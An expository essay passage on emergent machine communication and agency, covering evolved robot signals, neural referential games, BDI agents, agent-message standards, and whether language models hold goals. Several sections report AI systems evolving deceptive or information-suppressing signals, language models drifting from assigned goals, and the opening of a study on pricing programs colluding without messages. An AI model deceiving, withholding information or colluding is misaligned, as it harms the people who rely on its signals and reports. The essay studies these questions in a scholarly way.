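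Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten small robots in a square arena three metres wide. "Food" and "poison" stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the grey or black paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food paper and lost one if it was on the poison paper. It could also switch on a ring of blue light that the other robots' cameras could detect. Producing the light didn't lower a robot's score, but sharing the food could, because only eight robots could fit around it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

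Each robot had a very simple neural network that connected ten inputs (red and blue light in four directions, plus a food sensor and a poison sensor) directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the blue light. The food and poison inputs faded after contact, halving in about 0.7 seconds, and this was the robot's only memory. A 240-bit artificial genome set the strengths of the 30 connections. The first genomes were random, so the first robots had no information about how to move or find food. A program then selected a fifth of the robots and recombined and mutated their genomes to produce the next generation. Each run had 100 colonies and lasted 500 generations.

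The experimenters varied whether the ten robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the program selected the best 200 robots or all the robots from the best 20 colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with control runs in which the blue lights were disabled.

| Robots in a colony | Selection of | Signals that evolved | Colony's score, compared with no lights |
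|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light away from food | Lower |

When the program selected whole colonies of clones, the robots in 12 runs lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, probably because a robot could keep signalling while it fed. Yet no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signals or only the responses would have ruined the system, as in Lewis's signalling game. In two other treatments, robots lit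 up near the poison much less consistently (about 18% and 24% of the time, against 82%), and four runs switched to signalling near the food.

The unrelated robots that were selected as individuals evolved to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still tended to approach the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots in the early generations lit up at random, and that most of the blue light was at the food because they gathered there. Selection therefore favoured robots that approached blue light. Once they did, a robot could reduce the competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation.

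### Robots that evolved to go dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at how competition changes such signals. They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, selected them individually for 500 generations, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

In one experiment, the robots' blue lights came on at random half of the time. If six robots have found the food, an average of three lights will be on in an area covering about 2% of the arena, so another robot benefits from heading toward blue light. After nine generations, robots approached it. Biologists call a light like this a *cue*, because it gives others information although it did not evolve to do so. A *signal*, by contrast, is a trait that selection has shaped to regulate information.

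To measure the information, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They then recorded the proportion of the time, p₁ to p₄, that the food was in the quadrant of each rank:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)  
I = (ln 4 − H)/ln 4

The index I is 0 if the blue light is no guide to the food and 1 if it is a perfect guide.

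In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, the value it would have if the food were in the bluest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. Robots then crowded around the food, and selection favoured those that stayed dark there. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

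The information never fell to zero. As blue light became a poorer guide, other robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did less harm and selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. In another test, a much lower mutation rate reduced the time robots spent lit up near the food from 12% to 8%. The information stayed about the same because these robots found food more efficiently and gathered there more densely, so they could still give away the food's position partly by where they were, even though they lit up there less.

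### Networks that learn to refer

Neural networks can also develop a code through training. Researchers often use a *referential game*, a signalling game in which the receiver has to pick out the object the sender was shown. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, use a standard version:

1. The sender, a network whose connections start with random strengths, receives a list of an object's attributes.
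2. It produces a message, which is a string of symbols that do not yet stand for anything.
3. The receiver, a second network, gets the message and a set of candidate objects, and selects one.
4. A training algorithm calculates how each connection in both networks contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly.
5. The networks repeat this with many other objects until the receiver usually chooses correctly.

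The fourth step is complicated because an algorithm that makes small corrections can't work backwards through a choice between separate symbols. During training, the sender therefore produces a weighted mixture of symbols instead. Other researchers avoid this problem by rewarding both networks after a correct choice, which makes the choices that led to it more likely.

A simpler learning rule shows how a code can begin. Suppose the window sensor can send A or B. For each state of the window, it has a bag with one slip for each symbol. For each symbol, the controller has a bag with one slip marked "off" and one marked "on". Each device draws a slip at random and puts it back, adding a copy if the exchange succeeded. Suppose the window is open, the sensor draws A, and the controller draws "off", which counts as a success. The next time the window is open, the sensor will send A with probability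 2/3, and the controller will answer A with "off" with probability 2/3. The chance of success with an open window rises from 1/2 to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. B is now the better symbol for a closed window, because the controller answers B with "on" half the time and A with "on" only a third of the time. So B tends to become the symbol for "closed" without anyone choosing it.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, trace the modern form of these experiments to *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016). Early results showed that a successful code need not resemble a human one. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that two networks playing a game with pictures came to represent them in almost the same way, but that these representations did not capture what kinds of objects the pictures showed.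 If the receiver picks the photograph of a dog, we can't assume that the message meant "dog", because it may have depended on a visual pattern that people would not notice.

Newer codes are statistically more like human languages. Boldt and Mortensen searched automatically for the settings that produced the most human-like codes, judging each code by how well training on it prepared a language model to learn human languages. Their best codes did better than Hindi on this test, though Hindi was an outlier and the other human languages they compared did much better. This is evidence of similar statistical structure, but it doesn't show what the messages mean.

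Some of the most recent experiments use language models, which have already learned human languages. Talebirad and colleagues had pairs of copies of one model play 200 rounds with eight objects. The receiver saw four candidates each time, so guessing would succeed in 25% of rounds. With 25 possible messages and a private notebook each, the pairs succeeded in about 87%. When the models had only a record of the last 20 rounds, they succeeded in 66%, even though three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other object. The receiver used the candidates to work out which object was meant, much as people use context to work out which meaning of "bank" is intended.

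*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a more complicated task. One agent sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien, another has the list of treatments, and every character they send uses up time. With only 150 characters a round and a chance to agree on conventions between rounds, some pairs replaced English with codes such as "@L12gA", which meant a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most attempts under the tight limit still failed. But newcomers could partly learn a code from earlier messages and the actions that followed, even without seeing the discussions that defined it. They also asked about unfamiliar symbols, with messages such as "P7?", though nothing in the task or instructions told them to.

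### Signalling without listening

A message that varies with its sender's situation may still have no effect on anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does.

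Researchers trained pairs of networks on simple games. In each round, both networks saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions simultaneously. In the smallest games, with two actions each, a network's messages were correlated with its own next action. The mutual information between message and action was about 0.20, whereas it would be zero if the two were unrelated. From these figures alone, the networks seem to have been announcing their plans.

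Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The correlation was still about 0.20. The receiver never got the real messages, so the correlation could not have developed by helping the receiver. They also tested the networks from the original training by changing a message and calculating how the other network's choice would change. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made almost no difference.

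The messages correlated with the actions because the same internal layer supplied both. Training organised this layer around the action the network was about to take, so the messages varied with the action too. The correlation was 0.17 even when the researchers did not train the message output, but it fell to 0.03 when messages and actions came from separate networks. The messages were also of little use to the receiver, because it could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs.

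On the history view, these messages have no function, because the information they gave a receiver is not what kept them in use. They are like the click of the window sensor's switch. This distinction is also why researchers have to test what a message does. Removing the messages from a trained system is not a good test because, as Lowe and colleagues point out, networks can fail when any familiar input disappears, even one that carried no useful information.

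Positive listening can also occur without positive signalling. In the robot experiment with random lights, no robot's light depended on what that robot observed, but the others used the lights to find food. The robots that later turned their lights off at the food did meet the definition of positive signalling, because their lights depended on whether they had found it, even though this gave the others less information. So we can use the two definitions to check whether messages depend on anything and whether they affect anyone, but not to determine what the messages are for.

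### Whether the robots deceived one another

Yong (2009) reported the second robot study to the public under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, while Mitri and colleagues themselves wrote of "information suppression". The headline is defensible if deception is defined broadly. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tests language models in a game with hidden traitors, accepts that deception can include hiding information as well as making false claims. But in ordinary speech, a woman who draws her curtains before dinner hides her meal from people in the street without deceiving them, because nothing leads them to a false conclusion.

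The word "deceptive" fits the 2007 robots better. Blue light had indicated food, so other robots approached it, and some robots then gained by lighting up where there was no food. *After 150 years of watching* calls such behaviour "functionally deceptive". The term requires only that the behaviour evolved because it prompts a response that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The sender doesn't need any idea of what the receiver believes.

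If the robots also meant to mislead their rivals or hide the food from them, we would expect them to stop, as a person would, when the rivals left or when they needed the rivals' help to carry the food. The robots' networks make this kind of adjustment very unlikely. Their inputs run straight to their outputs, and apart from a brief memory of touching food or poison, nothing in them records what has happened or whether another robot has been fooled. A robot that goes dark at the food would presumably also do so in an empty arena, or in a new arena where only robots that arrived in pairs could get the food.

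So "selected to withhold a cue" seems to be the better description of the 2009 robots. It explains why they go dark, and it doesn't lead us to expect adjustments that they can't make. It describes how the behaviour spread through a population but leaves out the connections that make a particular robot go dark now. We can complete the explanation by adding those connections, without mentioning an intention.

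### Who supplied the code and who supplied the purpose

Researchers can misinterpret the blue lights, which counts against a defence that supporters of the maker view could offer, that the lights have no meaning beyond the researchers' interpretation. Someone who assumed that blue always meant food would have expected robots to approach it, and would have been wrong about the runs in which blue signalled poison. Since nobody had assigned either meaning, this is good evidence against the claim that a signal can mean only what people have decided it means. Searle could still hold that the robots understand nothing, and these experiments give no reason to disagree.

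The lights are easiest to explain on the history view. Blue stands for food in the runs where approaching it helped robots reach food, and for poison in the runs where avoiding it helped them stay away from poison. On the feedback view, a robot's steering and its signalling have to be considered separately. A robot that heads for a light corrects its course as it goes, but when it lights up, it gets no feedback on whether this has had the right effect on the others. The newcomer that sends "P7?" and then acts on the answer comes closer to communicating with a goal.

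The experimenters decide what counts as success for the robots, which is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that the robots have purposes of their own. Suppose a programmer swapped the plus and minus signs in the scoring program. The patch called poison would become the food, and robots that had been doing well would be failing, although nothing in them or in the arena had changed. A mouse is different, because arsenic would poison it however the experimenters scored the result.

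People also chose which robots to copy, and this largely determined whether the signals helped other robots or misled them. Trained networks show similar results. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) reports that "cheap talk" (costless, non-binding messages) helped prosocial agents negotiate but did not help self-interested ones. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states that a swarm meets its users' objective better when each robot's interests are closer to the group's.

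Still, nobody chose between the food code and the poison code, and nobody wanted robots to hide food or lure others away from it. The experimenters wanted to find out what would evolve. Their scoring rule therefore weakens the claim that the robots' ultimate end is their own much more than it weakens the claim that the robots developed the code and the means themselves. The second claim is weaker for some of the language models, because people asked for a code, though they left its details to the models. Talebirad and colleagues instructed the sender to develop consistent conventions, and the receiver's instructions in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) specify exactly how it will score points.

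Removing the score brings the experiments closer to natural selection. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* simulates robots on an island without an explicit measure of fitness. At first the robots could not respond to one another's signals and reproduced only by chance. Later their signals came to track their latitude, and reproduction increased. People still wrote the rules of the simulation, including those for reproduction. According to *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, most models of this kind fix at least one thing in advance, such as the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the possible signals. Someone who holds the self-maintenance view would also object that a simulated robot does nothing to keep itself in existence, so it is hard to see why reproducing should be good for it.

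## Whether software agents' messages express beliefs and intentions

The robots that turned off their lights near the food had nothing in their networks that anyone would call a plan. Some software agents do have parts that their programmers call "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", and an industry standard defined the messages between such agents in the same terms. These names are weak evidence that the agents have beliefs, desires or intentions, since a programmer could rename every part without changing what the program does. But the parts may still serve some of the functions that beliefs and intentions serve in people.

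### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman published a theory of practical reasoning, the reasoning by which people decide what to do. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe two steps in this reasoning. An agent deliberates about which state of affairs to bring about, then uses means-ends reasoning to decide how. Bratman's theory inspired belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. In these programs, beliefs are stored information about the surroundings, other agents and the program itself. Desires, or goals, are states to achieve, and intentions are commitments to achieving particular goals. The programmer writes a library of plans, with rules for when to use each one.

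Suppose the heating controller is a BDI program. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. It collects new events, in this case the window message.
2. It updates its beliefs, replacing "window closed" with "window open".
3. It looks for a plan that suits the event and its current beliefs. It finds one that consists of checking whether the pipes might freeze and then stopping the boiler, and this plan becomes a new intention.
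4. It carries out the next step of an intention. Checking the pipes is a goal in its own right, so the controller adds it to the list of events and starts the cycle again.

On the next round, the controller finds a plan for checking the pipes, which is to ask a weather service, and puts it on top of the first plan. An intention in such a program is therefore a stack of plans. When the weather service forecasts no frost, the controller returns to the plan underneath and sends the off command.

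Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a program needs to store intentions. Their example is an air-traffic system, then under test at Sydney airport, that worked out the best order for aircraft to land in and instructed the pilots. The wind could change while the system was calculating or while the aircraft were following its instructions. Reconsidering everything at each step would take time the system needed for acting, but if it never reconsidered, it might keep to an order that no longer worked. Storing the current plan as an intention lets a system carry on with it until something important changes.

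Programmers can choose how firmly a system keeps its intentions. Suppose the controller intends to have the bathroom warm by seven. Rao and Georgeff would call it "blindly committed" if it rejected any new belief or desire that conflicted with this intention. A "single-minded" controller would accept new beliefs and drop the intention if it learned that the boiler was broken. An "open-minded" one would also drop it if its desires changed, perhaps because it now put saving gas first.

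Intentions in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) controller do something quite close to part of what intentions do for people. A woman who intends to shut the window before work keeps to her plan, works out how to carry it out, and drops it if she finds the window already shut. The controller can do the same. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, complains that Rao and Georgeff's formal logic gives little insight into how intentions relate to plans. The relation is clearer in the programs, because their intentions are made of plans.

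The word "belief" has a weaker meaning here. Rao and Georgeff allow a system's beliefs to be a database, a set of logical formulas or a single variable, so the stored window value in the ordinary controller would count as a belief too. But the ordinary controller has nothing like the stack of plans, so it has no plan to keep to or give up.

### How a standard defined "inform"

In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of 56 companies and universities, published a standard for messages between software agents. FIPA (2002) defined 22 kinds of message, such as requests, refusals and proposals. For the kind called "inform", in which agent *i* tells agent *j* that φ is true, the definition has two parts:

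Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)  
Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or not-φ, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe what it reports, must not think that the receiver already has a view on it, and must intend the receiver to come to believe it.

Suppose the controller has restarted and lost its record of the window. It sends the sensor a "query-if" message asking whether the window is open. By the standard's definition, the controller may send this only if it neither believes nor leans toward either answer and doesn't expect the sensor to tell it unasked. The sensor believes that the window is open and can conclude from the question that the controller doesn't know. It therefore meets both preconditions for an "inform" message and sends one in reply. The controller may now conclude that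 the sensor believes the window is open and wants the controller to believe it too. Whether the controller believes it depends on how far it trusts the sensor. If the sensor had no information about the window, it would have sent a "refuse" message.

The standard has other message types for receivers that already have a view. If the sensor thought the controller wrongly believed the window was closed, it would have to send a "disconfirm". If it thought the controller was unsure but suspected the truth, it would send a "confirm".

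These rules suit agents that keep track of one another's beliefs, but they apply oddly to simple devices. Many sensors repeat "closed" every hour to show that they still work. A sophisticated sensor that knew the controller already had this information would break the rules by repeating it as an "inform", but a simple sensor can never break the second half of the precondition because it has no beliefs about the controller.

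FIPA did not require agents to have parts labelled as beliefs or goals. A goal could be an explicit entry in a BDI program or implicit in the "programming assumptions of a simple Java or database agent". This made the standard easier to adopt but made it hard to say which programs complied. FIPA admitted that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conformed to the definitions.

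### Checking a belief from outside

The American computer scientist Munindar Singh thought this problem showed that definitions based on beliefs and intentions were the wrong approach. In most real applications, agents come from different makers and work in different ways. Singh (1999) argues that such definitions don't suit these agents because nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions by a uniform method.

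Suppose a customer complains that a window sensor violates the standard by sending "inform" messages without believing them, and an inspector examines its program. If she counts only beliefs stored in a list labelled "beliefs", most working devices have none, and every "inform" they send violates the standard. If she also counts implicit beliefs, the manufacturer can claim whatever beliefs the standard requires. Even two devices with identical lists might act on them differently, because the rest of their programs differ. Whether a device complies would therefore depend on how its maker chose to describe it.

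Dennett could reply that the inspector should look for the beliefs that best predict what the sensor does. But on his view two interpretations can be equally good, which is a bigger problem for an inspector who has to pass or fail the device than for a philosopher.

Singh bases the meaning of messages on public commitments. A seller's agent that quotes a price commits itself to selling at that price if the buyer accepts in time, whatever either agent believes or intends. Singh expresses such commitments in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must hold later or until something else happens. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the seller kept its commitment. Similarly, the winning bidder in a human auction has to pay even if she never meant to.

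Sending "open" would commit the window sensor to the window being open. If someone looks and finds the window closed, the sensor has broken that commitment, and there is no need to ask what it believed.

This is a strong argument about how to write a standard, but it does not show that software agents have no beliefs. People's beliefs are hard to check too, and courts often enforce contracts without checking them. A sensor's commitment also seems to make sense only if a person or a company shares it, because the sensor cannot pay for wasted gas or feel bound to do better.

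### Promises about one's own behaviour

Promise theory, which the physicist and computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed in 2004, also does without hidden beliefs. It grew out of CFEngine, a program he wrote to manage large numbers of computers, each of which maintained itself according to a policy. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess 2026) applies the theory to people, machines and AI agents. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

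In this theory, an offer has an effect only if another agent promises to accept it. If the sensor promises to report on the window all day and the controller promises to accept reports from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., the sensor can influence the controller only during those 16 hours. Burgess writes the offer as +*b*, the acceptance as −*b*, and what gets through as their overlap. An off command to a boiler that hasn't promised to obey is an "imposition", and he expects impositions to work badly.

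FIPA's "inform" requires the sender to aim at changing the receiver's beliefs, whereas a sensor in promise theory promises only to send reports, and the controller decides what to make of them. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle and concludes from it that users are responsible for relying on a service that fails them. This goes too far, because if the only sensor on the market gives false reports, much of the blame belongs with its maker, even though the household's controller makes the final decision about whether to stop the boiler.

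Burgess also thinks that machines can have intentions in a simple sense. He defines intent as the selection, from several possible courses of action, of one whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. An automatic gearbox qualifies because it selects a gear. He notes that one can treat a simple machine's intent as a proxy for a human's, but finds this cumbersome because a table still "promises" to hold things up long after its inventor has died.

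The definition is clear, but it requires much less than being committed to doing something. The gearbox selects third gear without sticking to any plan, and the table doesn't select anything. The purpose that outlasts the table's inventor seems to be an assigned one, which people maintain by using the table.

In an earlier paper, *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation*, Burgess (2025) suggests that intentionality, by which he means a capacity to represent intent rather than aboutness in general, may be a fairly simple phenomenon that observers can measure. His method searches a stream of signals for patterns that recur at a moderate rate and take some effort to produce, because a pattern that occurs once may be an accident and one that occurs constantly is probably padding. In a book, this tends to pick out phrases that matter to the author, and it requires no knowledge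 of the language. It would be less reliable for devices. A window sensor might send "open" once a winter, which would look like an accident, while its hourly "closed" would look like padding. Burgess says that an observer's assessment is all we can have, but an observer who knew the sensor's job would assess both signals differently.

### Agents that write to one another in English

Agents built on language models don't need a special vocabulary of message types. A household's heating assistant could send the energy company's agent the message "Can we heat the house before seven at the cheap rate?" The agents still need a common way to find each other and exchange messages, and Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to provide one. Each agent publishes a "card" with its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a message that starts a task, which moves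 through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, instead connects an agent to tools and data, and specifies how to describe a tool and its inputs.

Both protocols fix the format of their messages and leave most of the meaning to the words inside, without defining a message by what its sender believes or intends. Agent2Agent also lets agents work together without revealing their memory or internal workings, so it avoids the problem of inspecting hidden beliefs. But it doesn't adopt Singh's solution. If the energy company's agent marks the task "completed" without having booked the cheap rate, the protocol doesn't determine what anyone owes the household.

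### Goals or role-play

The heating assistant may write, "I'll warm the bathroom first because you have an early meeting." If the assistant is a BDI program, a programmer could check whether it has stored a matching intention. A language model has no component labeled "intention," and philosophers disagree about whether anything in it counts as one.

Cappelen and Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defend the view that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from what the systems plainly seem to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from the computations inside them. They then reason that answering a question implies knowing something, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They argue that the systems' mistakes do not refute this, since people also make things up and plan badly.

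Answering a question plausibly involves beliefs and intentions when a person does it, but much depends on whether the system answers questions at all. Baker would say that it produces a sentence that *would* be an answer if a person had written it. Cappelen and Dever reject the suggestion that "answer" is only a metaphor here, and ordinary usage supports them. But people also say that a thermostat "asks for" heat, so ordinary usage alone isn't enough to establish their view.

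In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply an interpretationist approach, close to Dennett's, to language models. Language models offer far more behaviour to interpret than a thermostat does. If an assistant built on a language model checks the user's calendar, compares energy tariffs, asks about an early meeting and changes its plan when the boiler fails, the goal of having the bathroom warm at seven explains varied actions that no short rule would cover.

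In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures can act for reasons. His argument applies to language models only so far as rewards have shaped what they do, so a model trained just to predict text is a weaker candidate for agency than one that developers have also rewarded for finishing tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros would object that in both cases the standard of success comes from outside the model.

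*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, gives the best-known opposing account. It describes a chatbot as playing a character. The model produces the words of someone with beliefs and goals because such a character would say them. The paper's most telling example is the game of twenty questions. A model outputs the claim that it has thought of an object, then answers questions about it. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike an honest human player, the model had not settled on one object at the start.

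The example counts against intention in particular, because intending something means being settled on it. It is less effective against agents that keep notes. If the model first wrote "teapot" in a private note and read the note before each reply, its last reply would probably be "teapot" every time. Similarly, an assistant that writes "warm the bathroom, then the kitchen" in a plan and consults it after each step has something like the stack of plans in a BDI program. One can still call this role-play, but the character now has a plan that persists and guides what the system does next. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a role-playing system can do real harm, and a house gets just as cold if the system sends the off command in character.

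### How well language models keep to a goal

Two sets of experiments from 2025 tested whether language models really pursue the goals people give them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate a model's effort from its ability. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it, or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. They therefore gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with blocks, and tested separately how well the models could do the parts of each task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. From these results they predicted how well a model would do on the whole task if it used all its abilities, and compared the prediction with what it achieved:

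goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

Suppose that random choices would produce a tower 20 cm high, that a model's separate abilities would lead us to expect 40 cm, and that the model builds one of 34 cm. It achieves 14 cm of the expected 20 cm improvement over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 14/20, or 0.7. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

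In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested persistence by giving each agent a goal in its initial instructions and then exposing it to pressures towards competing goals over a long run. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. But every model tested drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text as that text got longer.

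Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Testing newer models with the same methods still wouldn't settle whether they have goals or only role-play a character who does. Either account can explain imperfect scores, since a model might pursue its goals imperfectly, as people do, or portray a determined character inconsistently. On either account, a good model would also be expected to score highly. Because the experimenters supplied every goal, neither study could show that a model had a goal of its own. The experiments measure goal-directed behaviour, and they show that it varies between models and can weaken during a task.

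### Speaking on someone's behalf

A machine might be able to assert or promise something even if it has no intentions. Philosophers call asserting, promising and warning "speech acts". A common account, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, holds that a speaker performing one must intend to affect the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognising that intention. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that this requirement is too strict. They replace intentions with "objectives", which a system can have without being conscious.

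They also distinguish objectives from goals. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal in roughly the feedback view's sense. To have an objective, a system must represent how the world should be changed, have the concepts involved, and be able to draw inferences from them. For example, a system whose objective is to put a marble in a bowl should be able to infer that the marble will then not be in the cup.

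People often perform speech acts on behalf of someone else. When a tax official writes that a resident of Missouri owes $198, the demand is the state's, and the official doesn't need the complex intentions that Grice described. Green and Michel think machines can act as proxies in the same way. They imagine two systems that police a German road. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and sends out automatic letters demanding €50. RobotCop patrols the roadside, asks drivers why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They say that Traffic I only signals that the driver owes money, because it has no objectives, while RobotCop can assert that the driver owes money and could even lie about what its radar recorded.

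Green and Michel's claim is about machines that people could build, not about any that existed in 2022. Whether it applies to a current language-model agent depends on whether the agent has objectives, which is close to what Cappelen and Dever dispute with the defenders of role-play. The RobotCop example doesn't help settle this, because Green and Michel stipulate that RobotCop meets their conditions.

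The distinction also matters less to the driver than to the philosopher, because if the municipality has authorised both systems, she owes the fine whether it comes from Traffic I or RobotCop. Similarly, if a landlord lets a heating assistant write to the tenants and it promises them 20 °C by seven, they can hold the landlord to that promise without finding out whether the assistant intended anything.

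## Whether the purpose belongs to the device, the network or the people

The promise to the tenants is the landlord's because the assistant writes on his behalf. But in the window and boiler example, the work is divided among a sensor that detects the window's state, a controller that selects the response and a boiler that carries it out. If the shut-off has a purpose, that purpose could belong to one of these devices, to all of them together, or to a larger system that includes the people in the house.

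### A heater and a cooler in one room

Suppose a heater set to 22 °C and a cooler set to 19 °C share a room that would otherwise stay at a steady temperature. Every ten minutes, the heater corrects a fifth of its own error and the weaker cooler corrects a tenth of its own. The temperature T stops changing when the two corrections cancel out:

0.2 × (22 − T) = 0.1 × (T − 19)

This gives 21 °C, which is nearer to the heater's setting because the heater is stronger. Every ten minutes, the heater then raises the temperature by 0.2 °C and the cooler lowers it by the same amount. Over a day, the heater supplies enough heat to warm the room by 28.8 °C, and the cooler removes all of it.

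Like the rival machines set to 20 °C and 17 °C, this pair returns to its temperature after a draught, so someone might say its goal was 21 °C. On the history view, that temperature is again a by-product.

One can also test the claim without knowing the history, by breaking a part or changing a setting. If the cooler fails, the room climbs to 22 °C, and the heater does nothing to keep it at 21 °C. If someone turns the heater up to 25 °C, the room settles at 23 °C. The cooler works harder only because the room is now further from 19 °C.

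Two heaters could share a set point of 21 °C and report their output to each other. In cold weather, each would supply half the heat. If one burned out, the other would double its output and keep the room at 21 °C. This is a good reason to say that the pair has the goal of maintaining that temperature, although each heater also has it separately.

Replacing parts also helps show where the purpose lies in the window and boiler example. If the household replaces the boiler with a heat pump, the network still aims at 20 °C. If the household instead replaces the controller with one set to 17 °C, the room goes to 17 °C. Among the devices, then, the temperature goal depends on the controller, even though the controller can't heat anything by itself.

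### When a network counts as an agent

The same question arises for groups of people, such as firms and courts. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit and gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings based on both.

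List argues that some organised groups really are agents. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and if an explanation requires an ascription, we have a provisional reason to think the ascription is true. Pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, because the individual workers are still the ones acting, even though they coordinate.

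The heater and the cooler fail this test because their two feedback loops explain everything the pair does. The window network does better on the three conditions, since it has a stored window value, a set point and a boiler to act with. But a short rule explains the shut-off just as well, so we hardly need to ascribe agency to the network. List suggests that some artificial systems with limited capacities are best viewed as advanced tools.

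A more elaborate network could have a stronger claim to a purpose of its own. List cites formal results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three devices have to stop the boiler only when a window is open, the house is empty and there is no risk of frost. Each device forms its own estimates, and the network takes a majority vote on each condition. If each device finds a different condition unmet, none of them would stop the boiler on its own estimates, but the network would stop it because two of the three devices find each condition met.

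| | Window open? | House empty? | No frost? | Stop the boiler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Device B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Device C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the network stops the boiler, although each device alone would have left it on. The decision depends on all three devices but belongs to none of them. (If a hub counts the votes, one could say that the hub decided, but each device could do the counting instead.) This is a good argument that a network can have its own view, but it doesn't show that the network has its own purpose, because people wrote the rule that the votes serve.

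List describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. He also notes that people make up a group agent but usually only design and start an AI system. The voting network falls between the two. It consists of devices, as a firm consists of its members, but the devices don't have to be agents themselves.

### Pricing programs that never exchanged a message

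Members of a firm usually coordinate by talking to one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could coordinate without communicating. They simulated a market in which two programs set prices for competing firms. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could remember only the previous period's two prices. They were not told to cooperate and could not send each other messages.

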